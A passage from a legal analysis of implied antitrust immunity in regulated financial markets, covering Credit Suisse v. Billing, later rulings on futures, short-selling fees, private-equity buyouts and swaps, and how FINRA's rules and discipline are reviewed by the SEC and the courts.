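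His first route to immunity was pervasive regulation, which could protect an SRO that the SEC closely supervised. Wesley thought the SEC's relationship with the NASD was different from its regulation of private businesses, so the banks could not claim the NASD's immunity. The second route was a potential conflict between antitrust law and a regulatory scheme that required or permitted activity antitrust law would prohibit. A court would also need evidence that Congress had meant to displace antitrust law. Wesley found none, and no one had argued that the SEC could force banks to tie or ladder.

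Under Wesley's approach, an SRO would have obtained immunity more easily than the firms it regulated. The Supreme Court did not adopt this distinction or consider the banks' status as private businesses in its analysis.

### The Solicitor General's middle course

The SEC and the Justice Department disagreed, as they had in *Gordon*. The SEC wanted immunity for the whole field of registered underwriting, even for conduct it might never authorize. The Justice Department's Antitrust Division accepted immunity for practices the SEC had approved, but its letter in *Billing v. Credit Suisse First Boston* (2005) told the Second Circuit that laddering and tying were different because the SEC had never authorized them or considered doing so. The Division found it "very difficult to imagine" that the legal conditions for an exemption could ever exist.

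In November 2006, Solicitor General Paul Clement proposed a compromise in the Department of Justice's Supreme Court brief in *Credit Suisse First Boston v. Billing*. The banks would have been immune for joint work that securities law permitted and for anything "inextricably intertwined" with it. Investors could still sue over prohibited conduct, but only if their complaint gave specific facts suggesting that they could prove their case without relying on protected conduct.

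Clement thought the investors' complaint might fail this test. It accused the banks in general terms of laddering, but its specific allegations were that the banks, sometimes jointly, had asked customers how many shares they would buy after the IPO and at what prices. That could describe ordinary book building. He proposed letting the investors rewrite the complaint. According to the FTC's summary of *Credit Suisse Securities (USA) LLC v. Billing*, the United States, the FTC and the SEC filed a joint brief asking the Supreme Court to set aside both lower-court rulings.

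Clement also warned that the immunity Pauley had granted would block the government's antitrust suits as well as private ones. The Justice Department had brought such suits over dealers' conventions for quoting stock prices and over hedge funds' trading in Treasury notes. Clement pointed out that Congress could write a narrower exemption that barred treble-damages suits but let the Justice Department keep enforcing the antitrust laws.

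### The four considerations

The Supreme Court reversed the Second Circuit on June 18, 2007, by seven votes to one. Justice Stephen Breyer wrote for six Justices, Justice John Paul Stevens agreed only with the result, Justice Clarence Thomas dissented, and Justice Anthony Kennedy took no part. Breyer said that a court must decide whether, "given context and likely consequences," the securities laws and the antitrust complaint are clearly incompatible. He drew four considerations from *Gordon* and *NASD*:

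1. Securities law gives a regulator authority to supervise the conduct.
2. The regulator exercises that authority.
3. Applying both bodies of law would risk conflicting guidance, requirements, duties, privileges or standards of conduct.
4. The conduct lies squarely within an area of financial market activity that securities law seeks to regulate.

Breyer called the first three factors "critical" and said only that he also noted the fourth. He later described all four as "elements" and found them all in the case. He did not say whether a defendant who satisfied only three could still win.

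The banks easily met the first two parts of the test. The SEC could regulate what they said to customers during a road show, and it could define and forbid manipulative practices. The SEC had also written detailed rules for these conversations and had sued banks that broke them. It had been less active in *NASD*, where it had made no rule on the mutual funds' restrictions.

The banks also easily satisfied the fourth consideration. IPOs raise money for new companies and spread their ownership among the public. The SEC and other financial experts considered joint underwriting, including road shows and book building, essential to a successful offering. Breyer wrote that these practices lie "at the very heart of the securities marketing enterprise."

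### A conflict between two laws that forbid the same thing

On the third consideration, the investors argued that securities law and antitrust law both prohibited the alleged conduct, so a bank could obey both by avoiding it. Breyer assumed for the sake of argument that the SEC disapproved of the three practices and would continue to do so. He still found a conflict, because he thought antitrust suits over forbidden conduct would discourage banks from lawful conduct that closely resembled it.

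The SEC's rules on laddering illustrate the difficulty. Before an IPO is complete, a bank may not ask customers whether they plan to place orders immediately afterward, or the price and quantity of those orders. But it may ask what positions they would like to hold in the longer term, such as three to six months, and at what prices they might build them. The rules on tying were similar. A bank could not demand extra payment in return for IPO shares, but it could allocate shares to a customer who had hired it for other services, provided the customer had not paid too much for those services. Applying that rule would require someone to judge whether the payment was excessive.

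The same evidence could also support either side. Suppose a banker and an investor discuss the investor's immediate and longer-term plans. The investor's lawyer might call the conversation proof of laddering, while the bank might say it was looking for people who would hold the stock. Breyer expected judges and juries in dozens of courts, without expertise in securities, to reach different conclusions about similar conversations.

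A bank facing treble damages would therefore avoid asking some questions that the SEC allowed or even encouraged. It needs the answers to set a sensible price, and poor pricing would make it harder for new companies to raise money. The SEC had warned of a "chilling effect" on lawful joint work. Breyer concluded that there was "no practical way to confine antitrust suits" to the practices the investors wanted to challenge.

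This argument is persuasive about the harm mistakes would do but less persuasive about who would make them. Investors could bring securities suits over nearly identical conduct, and generalist judges and juries would have to make many of the same distinctions in those cases. Breyer treated those suits as a reason antitrust suits were unnecessary. He could answer that securities plaintiffs do not get treble damages and must satisfy stricter procedural rules, but then the problem is the remedy as much as the court's lack of expertise.

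Breyer also suggested that only a securities expert could say whether the SEC's current prohibitions were permanent. He relied on *Gordon*, but in that case Congress had expressly let the SEC bring back a practice the agency had long allowed. The SEC had never approved the laddering or tying that the investors alleged.

### The use of Trinko

Breyer then said he thought the public would lose unusually little without antitrust suits, because the SEC was enforcing its rules, injured investors could recover damages under securities law, and Congress had instructed the SEC to consider competition when it made rules.

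For the last point he cited *Verizon Communications v. Law Offices of Curtis V. Trinko* (2004), in which a telephone customer alleged that Verizon had failed to help its competitors as the Telecommunications Act of 1996 required. The Act's savings clause keeps antitrust law in force. As the Congressional Research Service explained, the Supreme Court held that the clause did not create an antitrust claim where the only wrong was a breach of the Act. The Court also reasoned that antitrust enforcement tends to add little where a regulatory structure is already "designed to deter and remedy anticompetitive harm."

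In *Trinko*, the Court used this reasoning to decline to extend antitrust liability to a new kind of claim. In *Credit Suisse*, Breyer used it to help justify barring a familiar kind, an alleged agreement among competitors to impose extra charges. The regulatory schemes also differed, since the 1996 Act was meant to open telephone markets to competition, while the SEC must weigh competition along with investor protection and other goals. Wesley had cited the same page of *Trinko* for the more modest point that regulation can affect how a court applies antitrust law, for instance by leading it to use the rule of reason. On his view, the investors' suits could have continued.

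Breyer added that Congress had tightened the procedural rules for securities suits in 1995 and 1998 to screen out weak claims. He worried that plaintiffs would evade those rules by dressing "what is essentially a securities complaint in antitrust clothing."

Breyer rejected Clement's compromise because it would require a trial judge to separate permitted from prohibited conduct, which he thought antitrust courts would do badly. Clement had feared that without the compromise, underwriters might be immune even if they openly divided markets among themselves. Breyer replied that market division seemed to fall well outside the core activities of underwriting, and the Court expressed no view on it.

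### Stevens: no antitrust violation

Justice Stevens would have ruled for the banks without relying on immunity. He viewed agreements among underwriters on how to market an IPO, including its price, as joint ventures that promote competition and can almost never violate section 1. A new stock competes with a vast number of other securities, so he thought it "frivolous" to suggest that a syndicate could restrain trade in that market by manipulating the terms of an IPO. If the banks had kept money that should have gone to the issuing companies, they might have breached a duty to those companies, but that would not entitle investors to antitrust damages.

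He also thought that the cost of antitrust litigation and the risk of judicial mistakes should play no role in deciding the legal question before the Court.

Stevens's approach would have left antitrust law in force for the rare syndicate that did harm competition, but his account of the market is open to question. Kling (2011), whose defense of the majority appears below, also treated most stocks as close substitutes. He acknowledged, though, that the argument fails if investors do not see new issues as interchangeable with the stocks of established companies. The argument also does not cover collusion over the fees that banks charge issuers, because there may be few enough banks for them to have market power.

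### Thomas and the savings clauses

Justice Thomas thought Breyer's majority opinion was wrong to treat the securities laws as silent about antitrust. Both the Securities Act of 1933 and the 1934 Act contain savings clauses stating that their remedies are "in addition to any and all other rights and remedies that may exist." The Sherman Act had been law for more than forty years when Congress wrote those words. Thomas concluded that the Court had no conflict to reconcile and that the investors' suits had to proceed.

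Breyer replied that the government had made this argument in *Gordon* and that the Court had necessarily rejected it when it found immunity. He added that no one had presented it to the lower courts in this case. Thomas answered that none of the opinions in *Silver*, *Gordon* or *NASD* had analyzed the clauses, and that "omitted reasoning has little claim to precedential value." He also rejected the suggestion that the clauses protected only state-law remedies, reasoning that Congress had mentioned the states elsewhere in the same statutes when it meant to refer to them.

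Thomas has the better argument on the wording. But his reading would seem to rule out implied immunity under the two statutes, even for conduct the SEC had approved. The exchanges in *Gordon* could then have owed treble damages for commissions that the SEC had reviewed and allowed. The Antitrust Division had mentioned the clauses for a narrower purpose in a footnote to its 2005 letter. It doubted that Congress meant to bar federal antitrust suits over conduct that securities law prohibited while still allowing state antitrust suits over it.

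The Congressional Research Service observed that the investors might have lost even if Thomas was right. A savings clause preserves antitrust claims but does not create them, and Stevens thought the complaint described no antitrust offense.

The decision shows drafters of regulatory statutes that a clause preserving "all" other remedies may not keep antitrust law in force, as it did not for the banks' conduct. Breyer cited the Telecommunications Act, whose clause named the antitrust laws, as an example of a statute that settles the question expressly.

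### Critics and defenders

*Securities Regulation in the Shadow of the Antitrust Laws* (Kling, 2011) sets out and replies to the arguments of the decision's early critics, many of whom wrote in law reviews. Three of these critics, Chubbuck, Kahn and Lacour, feared that anticompetitive conduct in the securities industry would go unpunished. The SEC cannot award treble damages, and it may lack the resources to catch every violation.

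Kling answered that treble damages are meant to compensate for undetected violations. Immunity under *Credit Suisse* requires that the SEC supervise the conduct, and he reasoned that conduct the SEC has already noticed is unlikely to be well hidden. This is only partly convincing, because the SEC may know that banks sometimes tie or ladder without knowing that ten of them have secretly agreed to do so. Kling conceded that the SEC might miss particular violations, but thought criminal penalties and the SEC's power to suspend a broker's registration were sufficient deterrents.

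Stacey Dogan and Mark Lemley raised two doubts about the SEC. They described it as "first and foremost an investor-protection and information-disclosure agency," not one that looks for cartels. They also worried about regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to favor the industry it regulates. Banks have a large stake in each rule and can afford to comment on it, while the cost of weak competition is spread across the public. Others have pointed out that officials may hope to work for the firms they oversee.

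Kling answered the first doubt by arguing that investors are the consumers of financial services, so protecting them usually protects competition. The SEC must also explain how its rules under the 1934 Act will affect competition, and it may not burden competition unnecessarily. Courts can strike down a rule that ignores these duties. This argument is stronger for rules than for enforcement. A court can examine the SEC's reasons for adopting a rule, but Kling noted that judges are highly deferential when an agency declines to make a rule.

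He argued that narrower immunity would not solve the problem of agency capture, because a captured agency could authorize the practice and so protect it from antitrust suits. He thought broad immunity might even make the SEC behave better, because the public would know to blame the SEC for lax enforcement if it did not share responsibility for policing the banks with antitrust courts. This argument assumes the public will notice an agreement that neither the SEC nor a private antitrust plaintiff has exposed.

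Kling also believed that antitrust juries would award too much on average, even when they correctly found a violation, because awards cannot fall below zero but have no upper limit. Suppose the true harm is $10 million. If juries are equally likely to be $5 million too high or too low, the average award is correct. If the error is $30 million instead, they award either $40 million or nothing, and the average is $20 million before trebling. He expected juries' awards to vary more than the SEC's penalties. But judges can limit the largest errors, as the Second Circuit did when it found the judgment against ASME excessive.

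Kling's most original suggestion is that broad immunity might lead to more enforcement against anticompetitive conduct. If only approved conduct were immune, the SEC might worry that antitrust courts would misread a finely drawn rule and punish lawful behavior. It could prevent this by approving a whole practice, including the harmful part. With broad immunity, it can forbid the harmful part without exposing the rest to antitrust suits. Enforcement would increase this way only if the SEC wrote and enforced the stricter rule.

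### What became of "the minimum extent necessary"

Breyer quoted *Silver*'s rule that immunity may go no further than the 1934 Act needs, but did not apply it as a separate limit. He instead asked whether antitrust suits would seriously harm the securities markets and how much good they would do. The banks received immunity for laddering even though the 1934 Act does not need it to work.

*Silver* and *Billing* can be reconciled if courts cannot separate laddering from lawful book building. Protecting the lawful conduct would then require protecting some unlawful conduct too, so the broader immunity would be the minimum necessary. But Clement had proposed a way to test whether a court could separate them in this case, and the Supreme Court refused to let a trial judge try. Goldberg, in *Silver*, had trusted antitrust courts to give exchanges "breathing space" under the rule of reason, while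 Breyer, in *Billing*, thought the courts' mistakes were a reason for immunity.

Kling denied that this was a sharp break. He considered the "minimum extent" language a general presumption that could not decide concrete cases, and he noted that the SEC had turned against the challenged practices by the time the Court decided *Gordon* and *NASD*. He also cited *Pan American World Airways v. United States* (1963), in which the Court ordered an antitrust complaint about airlines' division of routes dismissed, even though the Civil Aeronautics Board disapproved of the conduct and had asked the Justice Department to sue.

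These precedents show that an agency's disapproval does not rule out immunity. But the SEC had previously allowed the practices in *Gordon* and *NASD*. As the Department of Justice had argued in its brief, neither case protected conduct that securities law had always forbidden. Kling accepted that the concern about courts misapplying the SEC's rules was a new reason for immunity, though he thought it consistent with the earlier decisions.

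*Silver* remains good law. Breyer distinguished it because the SEC had lacked authority over the conduct in that case, whereas no one could seriously dispute its power over the underwriting in *Billing*. He restated *Silver*'s holding on fair procedure accurately enough, but he mistakenly described Silver as a dealer whom the Exchange had expelled, when Silver had never been a member.

The effect outside the securities industry was less clear. The ABA Journal's *SG View Fails in Antitrust Case* relayed legal reporter Tony Mauro's prediction that courts might show similar deference to regulators in telecommunications and environmental law. Breyer's opinion gives that prediction limited support, since he wrote that the answer "may vary from statute to statute." Kennedy had made the same point as an appeals court judge in 1981, when he denied that there was any "mechanically universal doctrine"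 of implied immunity. He attributed the securities industry's favorable treatment partly to the financial crises that had led Congress to regulate it, and partly to Congress's decision to rely on self-regulation.

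## U.S. Futures Exchange v. Board of Trade (2020) and other rulings since Credit Suisse

After *Credit Suisse*, lower courts had to decide whether Breyer's four considerations applied outside securities law. The Seventh Circuit held that they did in *U.S. Futures Exchange v. Board of Trade of the City of Chicago* (2020), a case about futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates futures.

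### A clearing rule and a failed exchange

In 2003 U.S. Futures Exchange was preparing to open an electronic market that would compete with the Board of Trade of the City of Chicago, an established exchange that relied on floor trading. It hoped to start on February 1, 2004, about a month before a number of contracts expired and traders could move their business.

Every futures exchange needs a clearinghouse, which acts as the buyer for every seller and the seller for every buyer, so that neither side suffers if the other defaults. The new exchange negotiated with the Board of Trade Clearing Corporation, which already cleared the Board of Trade's contracts. Access to the outstanding contracts at that clearinghouse, called open interest, would have given the new exchange liquidity from its first day.

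When the Board of Trade learned of the talks, it proposed Rule 701.01. The rule required the board's open interest to move to the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, which had agreed in April 2003 to become its exclusive clearing partner. The CFTC approved the rule after more than a month of deliberation. U.S. Futures Exchange opened on February 8, 2004, without access to that open interest, and soon failed. It sued both Chicago exchanges under the Sherman Act, and the case spent fifteen years in the trial courts.

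The suit also accused the two exchanges of delaying the CFTC's approval of the newcomer by raising 54 objections and asking to postpone a hearing. The Seventh Circuit rejected this claim under the *Noerr-Pennington* doctrine, which protects businesses that jointly petition the government, even for something that would hurt competition. The steel company in *Allied Tube* could not use this defense because it had lobbied a private association. The doctrine does not cover fraud in a proceeding that resembles a trial, or petitions that are a baseless sham. The fraud exception did not apply because the CFTC had reviewed the application much as it would a proposed regulation, with private meetings and unsworn public comments. Nor were the objections a sham, since the CFTC had made the newcomer fix some of the problems its rivals raised. An incumbent may therefore slow a competitor's approval, even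 if it expects the approval to come eventually, as long as its objections are reasonable.

### Why the CFTC's approval brought immunity

*Noerr-Pennington* protected the exchanges' objections, but the exchanges needed implied immunity for Rule 701.01 itself. Judge Daniel Manion, writing for a unanimous panel, thought the facts met the *Credit Suisse* test "easily." The CFTC had authority over both exchange rules and clearinghouses. It had used that authority when it considered more than a dozen comment letters and approved the rule. The year before, it had studied the same competition concerns through a roundtable and a report. U.S. Futures Exchange did not dispute on appeal that clearing was central to what the CFTC regulates.

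On the risk of conflict, Manion relied on the CFTC's statutory duty to consider the public interest that antitrust law protects and to "endeavor to take the least anticompetitive means" when it approves an exchange's rule. The agency had acknowledged the letters warning of harm to competition and had decided that the benefits of innovation outweighed that harm. An antitrust court that condemned the rule would have overruled the agency's decision.

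The CFTC's approval of the rule decided the case, since it showed the agency using its authority and created the conflict with antitrust law. The decision is easier to defend than *Credit Suisse* and closer to *Gordon* because the regulator had examined the challenged practice and allowed it. The decision also partly answers Justice White's objection in *NASD*, because the CFTC had a duty to weigh competition and did so.

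The Board of Trade had lost an earlier immunity case in the same court. In the summer of 1989 it feared that the trading firm Ferruzzi, which held a large position in soybean futures, was trying to squeeze the market, according to Stavin's case brief *American Agricultural Movements, Inc. v. Board of Trade of City of Chicago*. It passed an emergency resolution to stop the suspected manipulation. In the antitrust suit that followed, the Seventh Circuit held in 1992 that immunity required "active, intrusive, and appropriately deliberative" scrutiny by the CFTC. The agency had taken no official action on the resolution, and its staff had made only an informal, nonpublic inquiry. The court called this supervision "casual and modest" and reversed a finding of immunity.

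The 1992 court had also considered it "extremely important" that no one could ask a court to review the CFTC's actions. U.S. Futures Exchange, by contrast, could have challenged the approval of Rule 701.01 under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs judicial review of federal agencies, but apparently chose not to. A data repository did use that route, Dodd Frank Update reported, when it sued the CFTC for approving a Chicago Mercantile Exchange rule that required use of the exchange's own repository for swap records. The company claimed in part that the approval violated the antitrust provisions of the Commodity Exchange Act, the main statute on futures, and the CFTC did not ask the judge to dismiss that part.

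Such a suit can overturn an approval, but it does not bring treble damages. That is a serious limitation for a new exchange, which may run out of money long before a court rules.

Manion also noted in a footnote that an exchange does not always need the CFTC's approval, because it can put a rule into effect by certifying that the rule complies with the law. The Board of Trade had asked for approval voluntarily, and that request obliged the agency to make a final decision. The Seventh Circuit did not say whether a self-certified rule could be immune. Its 1992 decision suggests that such a rule would be harder to protect, so an exchange that expects an antitrust suit has good reason to seek formal approval.

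### Does the test apply in every industry?

U.S. Futures Exchange argued that a securities case should not govern futures, partly because the CFTC regulates through broad principles and the SEC through detailed rules. The Seventh Circuit answered that the test "applies across regulatory boundaries." The method of analysis is the same for every industry, though the result may depend on each industry's regulations. Manion wrote that implied immunity is an antitrust doctrine, "neither a securities doctrine nor a commodities doctrine," and that a separate standard for futures would logically lead to one for every regulated industry. In April 2020, the court declined to rehear the case, according to *7th Circ. Won't Rethink Chicago Exchanges' Antitrust Row* (Atkinson, 2020).

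The ruling contradicts a prediction in Rebarber's *Credit Suisse v. Billing* (2011) that courts were unlikely to extend the immunity even narrowly to other heavily regulated industries. Her prediction was still nearly right, because futures are closely related to securities and the panel didn't need its statement about other industries to decide the case. The panel also said that the exchanges would have won under the 1992 standard. Weinstein (2019) had found that *Credit Suisse* changed the scope of implied immunity in finance but had surprisingly little effect in most regulated markets.

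### Short-selling fees: immunity without regulation of the fees

The Second Circuit's *Electronic Trading Group, LLC v. Banc of America Securities LLC* (2009) shows how far the test can reach within securities law. A short seller borrows shares and sells them, hoping to buy replacements for the lender at a lower price. Large financial firms called prime brokers find and lend the shares for a fee, which rises when the shares are scarce. Electronic Trading Group, a short seller, alleged that Goldman Sachs, Merrill Lynch and other prime brokers had agreed to label certain shares hard to borrow, whether or not they were, and had set minimum fees for them.

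The SEC regulated short selling closely but did not actively regulate these fees. Chief Judge Dennis Jacobs recognized that the outcome could therefore depend on how broadly a court described the conduct. If the court asked whether the SEC actively regulated the price of borrowing shares, the plaintiff would win on that question, but the brokers would win if it asked whether short selling was at the heart of securities regulation.

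Jacobs looked for the answer in how the Supreme Court had treated each consideration in *Credit Suisse*, and he ended up using several levels of detail:

| Consideration | What the Second Circuit examined | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| Heart of securities regulation | Short selling in general | The securities laws regulate it |
| Authority | The brokers' role in short selling, and their fees | The SEC could regulate both, though no provision mentioned borrowing fees |
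| Use of that authority | The brokers' role | The SEC had rules on finding and delivering shares, and had just held a roundtable |
| Conflict | The alleged agreement on fees | Antitrust suits would discourage lawful conversations between brokers |

The brokers' strongest argument was that antitrust liability would conflict with securities regulation. Under the SEC's Regulation SHO, a broker may not accept a short-sale order unless it has borrowed the shares, has arranged to borrow them, or has reasonable grounds to believe it can. Brokers therefore need to ask one another which shares are available and at what price. Jacobs thought a jury might treat the same conversations as evidence of price fixing, so a broker facing treble damages would share less information than the market needed. He also found a potential conflict because the SEC might one day regulate the fees.

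All four considerations favored immunity, so the Second Circuit did not have to decide what happens when some favor it and others do not. But the risk of conflict between securities and antitrust law mattered most. Jacobs chose the level of detail for the other three considerations by asking which would best help a court avoid that conflict. The Supreme Court declined to review the decision in *Electronic Trading Group, LLC v. Banc of America Securities LLC* (2010).

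Jacobs's point about conversations between brokers follows from *Credit Suisse*. The potential conflict is a weaker reason for immunity, since one can almost always imagine an agency with broad powers using them later. Jacobs cited a provision that lets the SEC permit an exchange to fix its members' fees by rule, but the plaintiff was challenging a private agreement, not an exchange's rule. Merrill Lynch thus obtained immunity for an alleged private agreement on fees. In *Gordon*, the exchanges' lawyer had conceded that much the same kind of agreement on commissions would not be immune.

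Jacobs also counted enforcement by self-regulatory organizations as evidence of active supervision. To show wrongdoing, the complaint alleged that some of the brokers had been fined for failing to borrow shares, and that federal prosecutors and the New York Stock Exchange were investigating inflated fees. Jacobs inferred from these allegations that the SEC and the SROs were doing their jobs.

### Private-equity buyouts: disclosure is not supervision

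In *Dahl v. Bain Capital Partners, LLC* (2008), the federal district court in Massachusetts refused immunity to some of the country's largest investment firms. Former shareholders of several companies had sued 17 defendants, mostly private-equity firms, which buy whole companies largely with borrowed money. The shareholders accepted that the firms could lawfully bid together in "club deals," but alleged a wider agreement to divide up the market for buyouts worth more than $2.5 billion each between 2003 and 2008. According to the complaint, the firms submitted sham bids or agreed not to bid, and sometimes gave the losing bidders a share of the final purchase, so shareholders received less for their stock.

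The firms argued that the SEC already supervised these transactions because a company being bought must file many documents with it. Judge Edward Harrington answered that the SEC "merely requires certain disclosures" and did not regulate the substance of the firms' conduct. In a chart they gave him at a hearing, the firms themselves had described the SEC as regulating underwriters' practices in *Credit Suisse* but only requiring disclosures in buyouts. He noted that a federal court in Washington State had also refused immunity in 2008 where the SEC did not regulate the substance of the conduct.

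Harrington ruled against the firms on all four considerations, but the lack of regulatory authority decided the case. If the SEC had no power over how the firms bid, it could not be exercising it, and an antitrust judgment could not contradict its decisions. His reasoning is less convincing where he says that the private nature of the buyouts left them "untouched by the securities laws." The firms were private, but they were buying publicly traded companies from public shareholders. If he had described the conduct as broadly as Jacobs later described short selling, he might have found that securities regulation covered it. The firms would still have had to show that the SEC could do more than require disclosure.

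In a later order, also titled *Dahl v. Bain Capital Partners, LLC*, Harrington refused to let the firms appeal his immunity ruling immediately. By 2013 the case had survived another attempt to end it before trial. The court narrowed the claims but allowed the shareholders to try to prove a conspiracy involving 27 transactions, according to Law360's *Club Deal Class Action Survives* (2013).

The buyout firms had avoided much SEC regulation, so they could not use it as a defense. Other industries may face the same trade-off if the government regulates them less. Bloomberg Law's *Deregulatory Zeal May Bring Antitrust Risk to Finance* (2025) warned that dismantling regulation could expose businesses to antitrust suits that implied repeal had previously blocked. The risk is probably greatest where a regulator loses its authority or stops supervising a practice. If it keeps its powers but uses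 them less often, the effect is harder to predict, because the Second Circuit required only that the SEC supervise the brokers' general role. Weinstein thought broad immunity in finance might leave the SEC and the CFTC to protect competition largely alone, and he considered them unprepared and often unwilling to do so.

### How Congress kept antitrust law in force for swaps

Congress can prevent this inquiry by stating in the statute that antitrust law still applies. It did so in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which reformed financial regulation after the 2008 crisis. Under the provision codified as *Antitrust savings clause* (2021), nothing in the Act or its amendments to other laws may be read to "modify, impair, or supersede" the antitrust laws "unless otherwise specified." This clause names the antitrust laws, unlike the clauses Justice Thomas had relied on, and a court soon had to decide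 whether that mattered.

Judge Denise Cote held that it did in the Southern District of New York's *In re Credit Default Swaps Antitrust Litigation* (2014), which concerned an alleged agreement among dealers to keep those swaps off exchanges. Judge Paul Engelmayer adopted her analysis in *IRS Antitrust MDL Plaintiffs v. IRS Antitrust MDL Defendants* (2017), a case about interest rate swaps ("IRS"). In a typical interest rate swap, one party pays a fixed rate and the other pays a rate that moves with the market. Investors had usually bought swaps from large banks, which profited from the gap between their buying and selling prices. After Dodd-Frank, new electronic platforms offered investors a way to trade anonymously with anyone. Investors and two of the platforms, Javelin and Tera, alleged that the banks had agreed to boycott the platforms.

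The banks would have had a respectable argument under *Credit Suisse*. Dodd-Frank had given the CFTC broad authority over swaps, and the agency had written detailed rules on where swaps could trade and how they had to be cleared. Engelmayer held that this did not matter, because the four considerations help a court infer what Congress wanted when a statute does not address antitrust, and Dodd-Frank did address it. The only question was whether some other part of the Act had "otherwise specified."

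The banks pointed to a provision forbidding swap dealers from restraining trade unreasonably "unless necessary or appropriate to achieve the purposes" of the statute, and argued that this exception restored the *Credit Suisse* test. Engelmayer disagreed, because the provision did not mention the existing antitrust laws. It added a duty that covered even a dealer acting alone, and the exception applied only to that duty. He also thought no one could credibly call a boycott of three new platforms necessary or appropriate to Dodd-Frank's purposes.

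The banks still had reason for concern, because the plaintiffs were treating their continued use of a permitted trading method as evidence of a boycott. CFTC rules allowed customers to request quotes from several dealers instead of trading anonymously. Engelmayer agreed that using the evidence this way would be improper and promised to exclude arguments inconsistent with the regulatory design. His approach resembles Solicitor General Clement's compromise, and it shows that he was prepared to attempt what Breyer had thought impractical.

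Even when a savings clause applies, plaintiffs must plausibly allege an antitrust violation. Engelmayer dismissed the claims for 2008 through 2012 because the investors had not plausibly alleged a conspiracy in those years, but he let the boycott claims for 2013 through 2016 proceed against most of the banks.

The clause also covers only Dodd-Frank and the changes it made to other laws, so it does not clearly remove an immunity that rests on powers an agency already had. The Seventh Circuit granted immunity for Rule 701.01 ten years after Congress passed the clause without discussing the clause, presumably because the CFTC had approved the rule long before 2010. If Congress wants antitrust law to apply throughout an industry that an agency already regulates, it would be safer to say so in the agency's original statute as well as in any new one.

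## FINRA and Alpine Securities: how a supervised body works today

An agency and then a court can review each disciplinary decision by the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an arrangement that *Silver* left for a later case. The NASD and the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange combined to form FINRA in 2007, and it took over work for which both had once faced antitrust suits.

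FINRA is a Delaware nonprofit corporation funded by its members. It oversees more than 3,200 firms, according to a Washington Examiner opinion article, *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026). *Double Deference in Administrative Law* cites research that found in 2012 that FINRA had nearly as many employees and as much revenue as the SEC. Since 1983 Congress has generally required securities firms to join an SRO, and FINRA is the only registered national association of such firms. A firm that FINRA expels must therefore usually leave the business.

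The SEC leaves the daily work to FINRA but can step in at almost any point. It can investigate and sue over the same misconduct, take away FINRA's power to enforce a rule, expel a FINRA member, or remove a FINRA director for cause. Judge Stuart Kyle Duncan of the Fifth Circuit listed these powers in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black* (2026), a horseracing case, to show what a weaker supervisor lacked.

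### How a rule takes effect

The Securities Acts Amendments of 1975 rewrote section 19(b) of the 1934 Act, which now requires FINRA to file each proposed rule with the SEC and explain its purpose. The SEC publishes the proposal and invites comments. It must approve the rule if it finds it consistent with the Act and reject it otherwise.

FINRA's Rule 2030, on "pay to play," went through all of these steps. In 2010 the SEC barred investment advisers from paying brokers to win them business from state and local governments, unless the brokers faced limits on political donations like the advisers' own. The SEC thus largely determined what FINRA's rule would have to contain. FINRA circulated a draft in November 2014 and filed the rule in December 2015. The SEC took comments, opened further proceedings in March 2016 and approved the rule that August. A firm that donates to an official must now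 generally wait two years before it can accept payment for soliciting that official's government on an adviser's behalf. Two state Republican organizations asked the D.C. Circuit to overturn the approval, and the court refused in *New York Republican State Committee v. SEC* (2019).

Section 15A(b)(9), also added in 1975, prohibits FINRA's rules from imposing any burden on competition that is "not necessary or appropriate" to the purposes of the Act. FINRA must address this in every filing. The standard is looser than in futures regulation, where the CFTC must try to use the least anticompetitive means. A FINRA rule can stand even if a less restrictive one would have worked nearly as well, provided the SEC considers the burden appropriate.

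Fees, administrative matters and certain interpretations of existing rules get less scrutiny because they can take effect as soon as FINRA files them, though the SEC has 60 days to suspend them. The SEC can also rewrite any FINRA rule later under section 19(c), which lets it "abrogate, add to, and delete from" the rules of an SRO.

### From a charge to a court of appeals

The 1975 Amendments are just as specific about discipline. Section 15A(h) requires FINRA to bring specific charges, notify the accused, hear a defense and keep a record. If FINRA imposes a sanction, it must state what the accused did, which rule the conduct broke and the reasons for the penalty. FINRA's Department of Enforcement brings the charges before a hearing panel, and the losing side can appeal to FINRA's National Adjudicatory Council.

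The accused can then appeal to the SEC, which decides for itself whether the conduct occurred and whether it broke a valid rule. Under section 19(e), the SEC may reduce or cancel a sanction that is excessive, is oppressive, or unnecessarily burdens competition. Under section 25, the accused can challenge the SEC's order in a federal court of appeals.

John Saad's case went through every stage, most of them more than once. Saad worked in Atlanta for a securities firm affiliated with an insurance company. In 2006 he claimed expenses for a business trip he had not taken and for a cell phone he had bought for someone else. FINRA charged him the next year. Its hearing panel barred him from the industry, the Council agreed, and the SEC upheld the bar in 2010. In 2013 the D.C. Circuit sent the case back because the SEC had ignored points in his favor, including that his employer had fired him before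 regulators discovered what he had done. FINRA and the SEC reached the same result again. The D.C. Circuit sent the case back to the SEC again in 2017, then upheld the bar in 2020, 13 years after FINRA charged him.

### What remains of a Silver claim

The 1975 Amendments also protect people in Harold Silver's position, nonmembers who depend on an exchange's members. An SRO that limits anyone's access to services that it or its members offer must tell that person the specific grounds and hold a hearing if the person wants one. The person can then apply to the SEC, which must set the restriction aside if it burdens competition unnecessarily. Private wires were a service that members offered, so if the New York Stock Exchange had ordered its members to disconnect Silver's after 1975, he could have demanded its reasons and then applied to the SEC.

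FINRA has a strong argument for immunity under *Credit Suisse* now that the gap in SEC review from *Silver* is closed. The SEC has authority over SRO discipline and regularly uses it, and an antitrust judgment against an expulsion could contradict an SEC order upholding it. A firm that FINRA punishes under an SEC-approved rule would therefore probably lose an antitrust suit. Some people still bring antitrust claims, including a broker facing charges of unethical conduct who added a Sherman Act claim to his constitutional objections in a 2023 case before the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia.

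If FINRA excluded a firm without the required hearing, the result would be less certain. The exclusion would be unjustified under the reasoning of *Silver*, but the SEC could now reverse it, so a court might leave the matter to the SEC. The firm would then regain its access but not collect treble damages. Justice Stewart, who thought Congress would never have enforced a hearing requirement through treble damages, would presumably have preferred that outcome. Brokers who agreed to shun a competitor without a FINRA decision would have a weaker claim to immunity.

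### The constitutional limit on private power

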